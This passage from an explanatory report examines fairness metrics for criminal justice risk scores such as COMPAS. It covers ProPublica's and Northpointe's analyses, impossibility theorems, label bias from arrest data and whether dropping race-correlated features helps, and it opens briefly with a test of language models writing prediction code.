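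Zhang and Coston sent each model 30 separate requests for each version of the task and got 9,240 responses. The table shows how often the code estimated the right quantity. The older group has six models tested in August 2026, and the newer group has five that were available in September.

| Models | Information in the prompt | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | No guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
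| Newer | No guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Older | How decisions affect outcomes | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Newer | How decisions affect outcomes | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The newer models nearly always wrote suitable code once the prompt included a plain-language explanation of how the decision affects the outcome and when staff would use the prediction. Their high score on the employment dataset without guidance may overstate their ability, because researchers have used that dataset to study this problem for decades, and their work may be in the models' training data.

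Without guidance, the newer models' responses often mentioned the problem but didn't fix it, as in 57% of the child welfare responses. Most of those also included a warning that the code did not predict what would happen without an intervention, but a developer who ran the code without reading the explanation would miss the warning.

Developers may rarely question a model's choices. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. In criminal justice, a similar choice would be whether to predict rearrest or reconviction. Zhang and Coston didn't test whether models detect that a recorded outcome is a poor substitute for the real one, such as arrests for crime. They point out that training only on suitable cases can correct for past decisions under the right conditions, but that measurement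 error has no equally simple fix.

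## What fairness metrics can show when arrest rates differ

In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. ProPublica and Northpointe, the tool's developer, mostly agreed on the numbers but judged the tool by different metrics. Researchers soon proved that a score usually can't satisfy both sides' metrics when rearrest rates differ between groups.

### The COMPAS dispute

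*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with two people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, had tried to ride off with a friend on a child's bicycle and scooter. She had four juvenile misdemeanours on her record and scored 8 out of 10 for risk of reoffending. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools. He scored 3, although he had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

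Two cases prove little, so the journalists also tested the scores of thousands of people, as ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes. They used a public records request to obtain scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They then searched county records for later arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases and found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

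Their outcome was a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing court. They called any score of 5 or more "higher risk", which combines Northpointe's medium and high categories. These are the results for the Black and white defendants whom they considered to have enough follow-up:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
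| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. When only scores of 8 or more counted as high risk, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them rose to about three. ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score than white defendants with the same age, sex, prior record, type of charge and later arrests.

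Northpointe used the same data to ask a different question. Of the people with a higher-risk score, how many had a new arrest? This share is the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = TP / (TP + FP)

The positive predictive value (PPV) of Northpointe's COMPAS tool was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Northpointe argued that a fair tool should have a similar PPV for every group, a condition called predictive parity. Overall accuracy and AUC were also similar for the two races. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp found that the scores were calibrated for both races. Lowenkamp also co-wrote the PCRA study.

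Both sides had overlooked a mistake in the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that ProPublica had correctly dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but had kept them if they did. This left 998 extra people with a new arrest in the file, which many researchers have since used to test fairness methods. Removing them changes some of the results:

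| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates stay the same because they depend only on people without a new arrest. The false negative rates change very little because the extra people had scores similar to those of others with a new arrest. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction. Northpointe's becomes slightly weaker because the gap in PPV grows from about 4 points to 6.

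More recently, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* used weighting, matching and a machine learning method to compare Black defendants with similar people of other races. It estimates that being Black raises a person's COMPAS score by 12% to 19%. This causal claim holds only if the comparison accounts for everything else that affects the score. The COMPAS questionnaire has more than 130 questions, but ProPublica's file contains few of the answers.

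### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ProPublica's results and Northpointe's are mathematically connected. Take a group of n people and let p be its base rate, the share who have a new arrest. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The number of true positives is the number of people with a new arrest, multiplied by the share whom the score rated high risk:

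TP = (1 − FNR) × p × n

From the definition of PPV, the number of false positives is:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate divides these by the number of people without a new arrest, which is (1 − p) × n. Putting the pieces together, n cancels out:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4:

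| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 400 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 325 | 260 |
| People without a new arrest | 500 | 600 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 217 | 173 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, then their false positive rates, their false negative rates, or both must differ. This is true whether the ratings come from a model or a judge.

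In ProPublica's data, the odds of a new arrest, p/(1 − p), are 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If everything else were equal, this difference in base rates would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white rate, but the actual ratio is 1.9. The remaining difference arises because COMPAS gave a higher-risk score to 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and only 52% of the white defendants who did. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants partly offsets this.

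A developer can choose which metrics to equalise, but each choice has a drawback. Chouldechova calculates that equalising both PPV and false positive rates would require raising the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%. The tool would then miss most Black defendants who go on to have a new arrest. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ and equalise the error rates, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. Two people with the same score could then get different ratings because of their race.

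She also shows why the error rates matter to defendants. If people rated high risk get the longest penalty allowed and everyone else gets the shortest, the average difference between Black and white defendants who have no new arrest is:

(longest penalty − shortest penalty) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

If a high-risk rating added ten months to a sentence, ProPublica's false positive rates would mean that, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants received sentences about two months longer on average than white defendants. Differences in criminal record explain only part of this gap. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a higher-risk score compared with white defendants, and still had 1.7 times the odds after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior record and type of charge.

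*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes minimising a weighted count of errors while keeping the gap in false negative rates within a small tolerance. This makes a solution easier to find than requiring exactly equal rates, but someone still has to choose the tolerance and decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

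A developer might hope to escape the problem by reporting probabilities instead of high and low ratings. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't help. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
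- **Balance for the negative class:** people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. The proof needs little more than averages. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so each group must satisfy:

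(1 − p)x + py = p

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the equations are 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4. Their only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone without the outcome scores 0% and everyone with it scores 100%. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have other solutions, such as giving everyone the same score.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. They don't recommend any one condition over the others.

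### Different error rates under the same rule

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination in the first place. An invented example shows why. Suppose everyone has either a 60% or a 20% chance of a new arrest, and a score measures this exactly. An agency rates everyone above 50% as high risk, without considering their group. The groups differ only in how many people have each level of risk:

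| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk, all rated high | 600 | 300 |
| Of these, new arrest | 360 | 180 |
| People with a 20% risk, all rated low | 400 | 700 |
| Of these, new arrest | 80 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 18% |
| False negative rate | 18% | 44% |

The error rates look much like those of COMPAS, although the agency applied one rule to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. The cut-off defines the rule, but an error rate also depends on how many people are far above or below the cut-off.

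To bring the second group's false positive rate up to 43%, the agency would have to rate about 214 people with a 20% risk as high risk. It could instead lower the first group's rate by giving low ratings to people with a 60% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cut-off to everyone. In their simplest model, a court should detain a defendant if

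risk ≥ cost of detention / benefit of preventing the crime

If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, the cut-off is 50%.

This objection weakens ProPublica's conclusion that COMPAS is biased, but it doesn't remove the unequal burden. In the example, a person who would not be rearrested is still more than twice as likely to get a high rating in the first group as in the second. An agency that deliberately used a lower cut-off for the first group would also produce a gap, so error rates alone can't establish whether an agency treated people equally. The objection also depends on the scores measuring the risk that matters.

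The choice of metric can affect the conclusions of a whole review. *Man and machine* (2026), which surveys AI in judicial decisions, cites a 2021 review that found pretrial tools about equally valid across racial groups, although three of the studies it covered reported lower validity for defendants of colour. The review relied on predictive parity, and *Man and machine* notes that comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

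### How a calibrated score can be unfair

Calibration also doesn't rule out discrimination, as Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their incomes and credit histories. If people of different races in the same neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated by race, but the bank turns away creditworthy people because of where they live.

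The same trick would work with defendants. Suppose three quarters of the people in North have a 60% risk of a new arrest and the rest have a 20% risk, so North's average is 50%. In South only a quarter have a 60% risk, and the average is 30%. Within each neighbourhood, these figures are the same for both racial groups, but 80% of the first group and 20% of the second live in North. An agency that wants to detain more of the first group ignores individual records, scores each person by their neighbourhood's average risk and detains anyone with a score of 50%.

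The score is perfectly calibrated by race. Yet the agency detains 57% of the first group's low-risk members and 8% of the second group's. An auditor could expose this by testing whether the discarded records improve the predictions, but not by testing calibration. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a careless developer could cause the same harm by leaving out important inputs.

If a test only requires people with the same score to have the same outcome rate in every group, an accurate score would still pass after being reversed, so that a 90% risk became 10%. This is why Kleinberg and colleagues also require the score to equal the actual rate.

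### What label bias does to each metric

So far the outcome has been a new arrest, but the public cares about new crimes. If police arrest only people who have offended, then:

chance of offending = chance of rearrest / chance that an offender is arrested

Suppose police arrest 4 in 10 offenders in the first group and 2 in 10 in the second. A score of 10% that is perfectly calibrated for rearrest then corresponds to a 25% chance of offending in the first group and a 50% chance in the second. The score understates the risk of offending in both groups, and does not show that members of the second group are twice as likely to offend as first-group members with the same score.

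To see the effect on other metrics, suppose each group has 1,000 people, with 600 rated high risk in the first group and 300 in the second. People rated high risk have a score of 10%, and everyone else has a score of 4%.

| | First group, arrests | First group, offending | Second group, arrests | Second group, offending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the outcome | 7.6% | 19% | 5.8% | 29% |
| PPV | 10% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
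| False positive rate | 58% | 56% | 29% | 21% |
| False negative rate | 21% | 21% | 48% | 48% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The arrest data make the first group look riskier, although its members offend less. Predictive parity and calibration hold exactly for arrests but fail badly for offending. The measured false positive rates are too high in both groups because a flagged offender who escapes arrest counts as a false positive. The true gap between the groups' rates is larger than the measured one.

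The false negative rates are correct only because this example gives every offender in a group the same chance of arrest, so those arrested are typical of the group's offenders. If police watched people with long records more closely, the arrested offenders would tend to have higher scores than those who weren't arrested, and the false negative rates would be wrong too.

A developer who relies on biased labels may even make a model less fair while trying to improve it. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) demonstrates this with software that traces the outlines of objects in images. The researchers deliberately corrupted the training labels for one group, which let them test the software against both the corrupted and the clean labels. When they raised the corruption level from 50% to 75% on a dataset of faces, the accuracy gap measured on the corrupted labels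 fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the true gap, measured on the clean labels, rose from 5.5 to 17.0. Criminal justice researchers have no clean labels they could use to detect such a mistake.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* applies similar reasoning to the accuracy a score may lose when it is made fairer. A fairness constraint that makes the score less accurate at predicting rearrest might leave it just as accurate, or more accurate, at predicting offending. Rearrest data can't show whether it does.

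### How much label bias would change the verdict on COMPAS?

Researchers without records of offending can still calculate how much label bias would overturn a result. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for COMPAS in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. To simplify the calculation, they assumed that police made no false arrests, that the records captured all reoffending by Black defendants, and that some white defendants reoffended without being arrested.

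Let h be the number of these hidden offenders, of whom h₁ had a higher-risk score and h₀ a low one. The true values for white defendants, marked with a star, are:

FPR* = (FP − h₁) / (FP + TN − h)

FNR* = (FN + h₀) / (FN + TP + h)

PPV* = (TP + h₁) / (TP + FP)

About 294 hidden offenders, or 12% of the white defendants, would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. Nobody knows what scores they would have had, so the table applies the formulas to ProPublica's counts under three assumptions:

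| | White, recorded | White, hidden offenders all scored low | White, hidden offenders scored like arrested ones | White, hidden offenders all scored higher | Black, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 29% | 16% | 5% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 60% | 48% | 37% | 28% |
| PPV | 59% | 59% | 77% | 94% | 63% |

Both gaps in error rates remain in every column even though the reoffending rates are equal. Many people attribute such gaps to different base rates, but equal base rates only make it possible for a score to satisfy all the metrics and don't guarantee that it will.

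The gaps could be larger than ProPublica reported. The gap in false positive rates would be smaller than reported only if fewer than about 23% of the hidden offenders had a higher-risk score. The gap in false negative rates would be smaller only if more than about 52% did. These can't both be true, so at least one gap must be as large as reported or larger.

Calibration is also sensitive to hidden offenders. COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of calibration by race on the recorded data (p = 0.49), but it would fail with 20 hidden offenders if they all had a score of 8. It would take 30 if no more than about 10% of the offenders at any score could be hidden. The recorded AUC for white defendants is about 0.69, but with enough hidden offenders to equalise the reoffending rates, the true value could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

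Label bias can also make a well-calibrated score look biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a second model from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it overestimated white people's risk of rearrest compared with Black people's. If 6.9% of the white people who reoffended had escaped arrest, the same model could be calibrated for reoffending. In that case, a developer who adjusted it to match the arrest records would introduce a bias.

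These results show how much label bias would matter but don't measure how much exists. The widest ranges depend on hidden offenders having extreme scores, which is unlikely. The direction of the bias is also an assumption. If Broward County's police were less likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones, as in the 16-state data on violent crime, more of the hidden offenders would be Black, and correcting for them could shift the results the other way.

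### Time to rearrest

Most of these tests ask only whether someone had a new arrest within two years. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, also considered when it happened. Let τ be the time until rearrest and M a person's COMPAS category of low, medium or high. Their criterion, counterfactual racial parity, requires that for every time t and every category m:

P(τ > t given M = m, if race were set to Black) = P(τ > t given M = m, if race were set to white)

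The condition is that changing how others perceive a person's race would not change that person's chance of remaining free of arrest, as long as the risk category stayed the same. Nobody can run this experiment, so Han and colleagues argue that if the COMPAS category captured everything relevant to rearrest, Black and white defendants in the same category would be rearrested at the same rate. A difference would mean that something else, such as housing, work or social support, was affecting rearrest.

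They tested this on about 10,000 defendants in ProPublica's data with a log-rank test. Each time someone in a category has a new arrest, the test works out how many of the arrests each group would have if both faced the same risk:

expected arrests in a group = arrests that day × group's share of the people still being followed

If 40 of the 100 people still being followed on a given day are Black and 5 of the 100 are newly arrested, 2 of those arrests are expected to be of Black people. The test adds up the differences between actual and expected arrests over the whole period. If someone returns to custody for another reason, such as missing a probation meeting, the researchers stop following that person.

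Han and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white defendants in the medium and high categories. In the low category, the two groups looked similar at first, but the difference became significant (p < 0.05) with more than about seven months of follow-up, and Black defendants had new arrests sooner. They suggest that disadvantages in housing and employment may build up over time, though they had no data on either.

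There are simpler explanations. The low category covers scores from 1 to 4, and white defendants' scores were more concentrated at the bottom of the scale. White defendants in this category would therefore tend to have lower scores than Black defendants and to be arrested later, even if each score meant the same for both groups. The seven-month delay could also reflect sample size, because a constant difference becomes easier to detect as arrests accumulate. Heavier policing of some neighbourhoods would also produce this pattern, since the outcome measured is arrest.

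### Can these metrics show that a model has learned race?

Researchers calculate all of these metrics from people's scores, outcomes and recorded race, without using the model's inputs. If one model uses race directly and another uses only prior arrests, but each person gets the same score from both, the two models will get identical results on every metric.

| Metric | What a comparison between groups can show | Why it can't show whether the model has learned race |
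|---|---|---|
| Average score | Whether one group gets higher scores | The groups' records may differ for reasons the model didn't infer from race, and a developer can use race to make the averages equal |
| False positive and false negative rates | Which group bears more of each kind of error | Different levels of risk produce gaps even if the model ignores race |
| PPV | Whether a high rating is equally likely to precede an arrest | It depends on how far above the cut-off each group's scores are |
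| AUC within each group | Whether the score ranks people equally well in each group | Adding the same amount to every Black person's score would leave it unchanged |
| Calibration | Whether the same score means the same chance of rearrest | A model can be calibrated with or without using race |
| Time to rearrest | Whether people in the same risk category have new arrests at the same pace | A difference could come from policing, living conditions or the width of the category |

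Calibration is the easiest of these metrics to misread. If a score is calibrated by race, knowing someone's race in addition to their score doesn't improve the prediction of rearrest. This could mean that race has no bearing on rearrest among people with similar records, or that the model's other inputs already supply the information race would add. Zeng and colleagues' finding that adding race barely improved predictions has the same two possible explanations. To tell which is true, researchers have to change the model's inputs or examine how it uses them.

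## Does dropping a race-correlated feature make predictions better or worse?

The usual advice for building a predictive model is to include every available input. Useful inputs improve the predictions, and a well-fitted model gives useless ones little weight. On this view, a developer who drops neighbourhood from a risk score because it correlates with race gives up accuracy for fairness.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a feature can make predictions worse when the model is trained on a biased substitute for the outcome that matters. For example, adding a feature to a model trained on rearrest data generally improves its predictions of rearrest but can worsen its predictions of reoffending.

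### Two people with the same record

Suppose two people each have three prior arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and where people live has no effect on how much they offend. It takes fewer offences to collect three arrests where there are more police, so the person in the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably offended less and, if habits persist, will offend less in future. But each of that person's offences is more likely to end in an arrest, so a model trained on arrests may give them the higher risk score.

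The earlier example of two groups that offend equally can put numbers on this, if we treat the groups as neighbourhoods, with police arresting 20% of offenders in one and 40% in the other. These are the people who have no record after the first period:

| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| People without a record | 940 | 880 |
| Of these, offend in period two | 240 (25.5%) | 180 (20.5%) |
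| Of these, arrested in period two | 48 (5.1%) | 72 (8.2%) |

A clean record is stronger evidence of good behaviour in a neighbourhood where police catch more offenders. A model that ignores neighbourhood gives everyone with a clean record a score of 6.6%. A model that uses neighbourhood gives them 5.1% where police catch fewer offenders and 8.2% where police catch more. These scores are accurate for arrests but rank the two neighbourhoods in the wrong order for offending.

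### The linear model

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this reasoning into a model with two periods. Z is the level of policing where a person lives, B is the person's criminal behaviour and A is their arrests:

B₀ = βZ + noise

B₁ = βZ + noise

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise

A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + noise

Here α is the direct effect of policing on arrests, γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests, and β is the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour. The noise terms for B₀ and B₁ have covariance δ, which makes each person's behaviour similar in both periods. The developer never sees B₀ or B₁. Every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

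A simple model predicts A₁ from A₀ alone, and a complex one also uses Z. The table shows each model's mean squared error when α, γ and δ are all 0.4, calculated from the formulas in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' supplement. Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1.

| Inputs | Arrests, β = 0 | Behaviour, β = 0 | Arrests, β = 0.5 | Behaviour, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
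| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, adding it improves the prediction of arrests but makes the prediction of behaviour worse than having no model. If its effect (β) is 0.5, adding it improves both. Adding it starts to improve the prediction of behaviour at a β of about 0.38, so with these settings, neighbourhood must affect behaviour almost as strongly as policing directly affects arrests before including it helps predict behaviour.

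### When to leave a feature out

The general theorem doesn't depend on this particular model. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded label, X the inputs the model already has and Z the feature in question. Ŷ is the best prediction of the label from X and Z together. If error means mean squared error in predicting the true outcome, then:

error with Z − error without Z = G − 2 × E[Cov(Ŷ, Y given X)]

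G = E[Var(Y′ given X)] − E[Var(Y′ given X and Z)]

G is how much Z improves the prediction of the label, and it is never negative. Adding Z therefore increases the error on the true outcome unless the new predictions move far enough in the same direction as the true outcome among people with the same X.

A developer should therefore leave out a single feature with a linear effect on the prediction if, among people with the same other inputs, the feature's correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs.

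Dropping a feature can also help when its covariances with the true outcome and with the label have the same sign. The same equation implies that dropping it helps whenever its covariance with the true outcome is less than half its covariance with the label. A model can therefore get the direction of a feature's effect right and still predict worse with the feature than without it, if using arrests as the label more than doubles the feature's apparent importance.

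The usual advice holds if the label differs from the true outcome only by random error unrelated to any of the inputs. The supplement proves that extra information can't increase the expected error in that case. Clerical mistakes that are equally common for everyone might meet this condition, but arrest rates that vary by neighbourhood don't.

A developer can use criminal records to check only the half of the rule that concerns how a feature relates to rearrest. For the feature's relationship to reoffending, the developer has to use other evidence or make an assumption.

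### A test on felony arrests

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried out such assumptions on 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict actual rearrests. The simple one used age and the number of prior arrests. The complex one also used whether the latest arrest was in a "high policing" district, meaning one with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

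They had no data on reoffending, so they simulated it. They gave each person this probability of committing a new offence:

log odds of offending = −1 − age/100 + (prior arrests)/2 + ρ × (high-policing district)

They chose the weights on age and prior arrests to resemble those in a regression on real rearrests, and tried values of ρ from −2 to 2. For a 30-year-old with two prior arrests, the formula gives a 43% chance of offending outside a high-policing district. Inside one, the chance is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is 1.

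The simple model had the higher AUC for simulated offending when ρ was negative, and the complex model did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The choice of features therefore depends on an assumption about crime that the simulation can't test. The simulation also assumes that prior arrests predict offending about as well as they predict rearrest, so it tests only for bias related to location.

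The true ρ could have either sign. More police would tend to make it negative, as the example of two people with the same record illustrates. But the researchers defined high-policing districts by their arrests, and the mapping of six US cities showed that places with many arrests often also have more reported crime. If people arrested in those districts are more likely to offend than others with the same age and record, the model should include location.

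In healthcare, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could measure something closer to the true outcome. Some US health systems use predicted medical costs to choose patients for extra care, although costs also reflect access to treatment. The researchers trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 inputs and one with 128 that left out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. The data were an artificial version of real records, made to protect patients' privacy, so the exact gains are uncertain.

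They suggest that developers measure the true outcome for a sample of people if they can't afford to measure it for everyone, and use that sample to choose the features. For risk scores, this could mean asking some defendants in confidence about their offending, though they may not answer honestly.

### The case for using race openly

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that hiding information from a model is the wrong way to make it fairer. In their view, fairness should change how officials use a prediction, but not how developers make it. Developers would use all the available data, including race, and officials could then apply different cut-offs to different groups. In their college admissions example, including race made the results both fairer and more efficient.

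The argument for including race is strongest when the same record predicts different rearrest rates in different groups. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white defendants each have two prior arrests, and that 30 of the Black defendants and 50 of the white defendants are later rearrested. A model without race gives all 200 a score of 40%, which is too high for the Black defendants and too low for the white ones. Adding race changes the scores to 30% for the Black defendants and 50% for the white ones, which match the actual rates.

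The federal PATTERN tool seems to overstate Black women's risk relative to white women's, so adding race to the model would lower Black women's scores.

But the exclusion rule applies to race as it does to any other feature. Suppose Black people have more new arrests than white people with the same record only because police watch them more closely. Adding race would then raise their scores even though they offend no more often, so the developer should leave race out. With PATTERN, however, Black women have lower recorded reoffending than white women with the same general score. If police are at least as likely to arrest Black offenders as white ones, the gap in actual reoffending would be even larger. Race would then predict recorded and actual reoffending in the same direction, so including it would improve the score.

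The same four researchers also proposed a way to deal with a biased label in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020). They would first predict the recorded outcome as well as possible, using everything in the data. They would then convert that prediction into a prediction of the true outcome, using prior beliefs about how the recorded and true outcomes are related.

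In the example with two neighbourhoods, this means dividing each score by the local chance that an offender gets arrested. The model's scores of 5.1% and 8.2% become 25.5% (5.1/0.2) and 20.5% (8.2/0.4), which are the true rates of offending. A model without neighbourhood could at best give everyone the average of 23.1%. Keeping the feature is therefore better if the developer knows the chance of arrest in each neighbourhood. But if the developer wrongly believed that police in the heavily policed neighbourhood caught 30% of offenders instead of 40%, the corrected score there would be 27%, and the ranking would be wrong again. Dropping neighbourhood is the safer choice for someone who suspects a large bias but can't estimate it.

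US law may also prevent courts from using race openly. In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) cites a 2014 article by the legal scholar Sonja Starr, who found a general consensus that using race in sentencing would be unconstitutional. A developer may therefore be limited to features that correlate with race, such as neighbourhood.

### What neighbourhood adds to a risk score

Jabri studied 4,775 Black, white and Hispanic men in Broward County, using court records to find the census tract (a small statistical area) where each man lived. The COMPAS questionnaire asks about crime and gangs in a defendant's neighbourhood, but its developer doesn't disclose how the recidivism score uses the answers. Jabri therefore estimated how closely the scores followed the Black and Hispanic shares of each tract's population and its levels of poverty, education and employment.

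These facts accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores that Jabri's model explained, but about 21% of the gap between Black and white men's average scores. Among men with the same age, charge and record, a tract poverty rate about 14 percentage points higher went with the same rise in score as one more prior arrest or charge.

Jabri then tested whether neighbourhood helps to predict a new arrest within two years. The test added the five neighbourhood facts to a logistic regression that already included age, charge and criminal history. Pseudo-R², a measure of fit where 0 means no better than giving everyone the average, rose from 0.094 to 0.097 in one version of the test and stayed at 0.095 in another. Age and prior record each added more than ten times as much as the neighbourhood facts.

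Finally, Jabri subtracted the estimated contribution of neighbourhood from the COMPAS scores while rating the same number of men high risk. The weights came from a random half of the men, and these results are for the other half:

| | All | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, COMPAS | 62.8% | 59.0% | 68.5% |
| Correct predictions, neighbourhood removed | 62.5% | 60.0% | 66.4% |
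| False positive rate, COMPAS | 37.8% | 50.7% | 21.9% |
| False positive rate, neighbourhood removed | 38.2% | 47.5% | 27.1% |
| False negative rate, COMPAS | 36.1% | 28.1% | 54.2% |
| False negative rate, neighbourhood removed | 36.1% | 29.9% | 49.0% |

Removing neighbourhood reduced the racial gap in false positive rates from 29 points to 20. Overall accuracy fell by 0.3 points, a difference of about seven men at most, which could easily be due to chance. Predictions became slightly more accurate for Black men and less accurate for white men.

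The exercise probably overstates how much dropping neighbourhood would reduce the gap. Jabri removed it from finished scores, but a developer would retrain the model. Retraining could give more weight to other race-correlated inputs, as it did to prior record when Yang and Dobbie deleted race. The five facts may also be proxies for things COMPAS measures that Jabri couldn't see, such as whether a defendant's friends have been in trouble. Jabri assumes that police are equally likely to arrest offenders of every race, so the study can't show whether neighbourhood helps to predict crime.

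That last limitation matters less for overall accuracy than it might seem because, under the exclusion theorem, a feature that barely changes the predictions can't make them much better or worse as predictions of reoffending. The case for dropping neighbourhood from a score like this one therefore depends mainly on its effect on racial disparities.

### Does a fairness constraint cost accuracy?

A developer can also keep every feature and constrain the scores. Critics argue that this makes predictions less accurate, so courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the critics measure accuracy by how well the scores predict rearrest, while the public cares about violent crime. They add that a constraint could correct for racial bias in arrests.

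They tested two constraints on COMPAS data, then compared the resulting predictions with actual rearrests. One constraint required equal shares of Black and non-Black people to be rated high risk, and the other required similar error rates. The article reverses the usual meaning of a "positive" in these results, so the table restates its counts for 1,244 people:

| | Black people rated high risk | Others rated high risk | Correct about rearrest | Rearrested people rated low risk |
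|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before requiring equal shares | 35% | 13% | 74% | 52% |
| After | 2% | 1% | 66% | 95% |
| Before requiring similar error rates | 48% | 22% | 77% | 34% |
| After | 25% | 10% | 76% | 59% |

The model with equal shares achieved them by rating almost everyone low risk. It was barely more accurate than rating everyone low risk, which would be right 65% of the time. Racial bias in arrests can't explain this loss, because the model missed 95% of the people with new arrests in both groups. The constraint on error rates reduced accuracy by less than one point, but that model also missed many more people who were rearrested.

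Other methods appear to equalise scores with less loss of accuracy. The adversarial network described earlier nearly eliminated the racial gaps on Broward data and lowered AUC by only 0.02, and Johndrow and Lum's adjusted inputs lowered it by 0.01. These losses are small even when accuracy is measured against rearrest, so the case for a constraint doesn't have to rely on the argument that arrest data are biased.

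Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that models make existing bias worse. In their COMPAS data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score. They trained a logistic regression on the same data, and it predicted high risk for Black people 2.66 times as often as for others. They attribute 79% of the bias in these predictions to the data and 21% to the model. But the 21% is the increase in the disparity as a share of the original disparity in the data. As a share of the final disparity, the model's contribution is about 17%.

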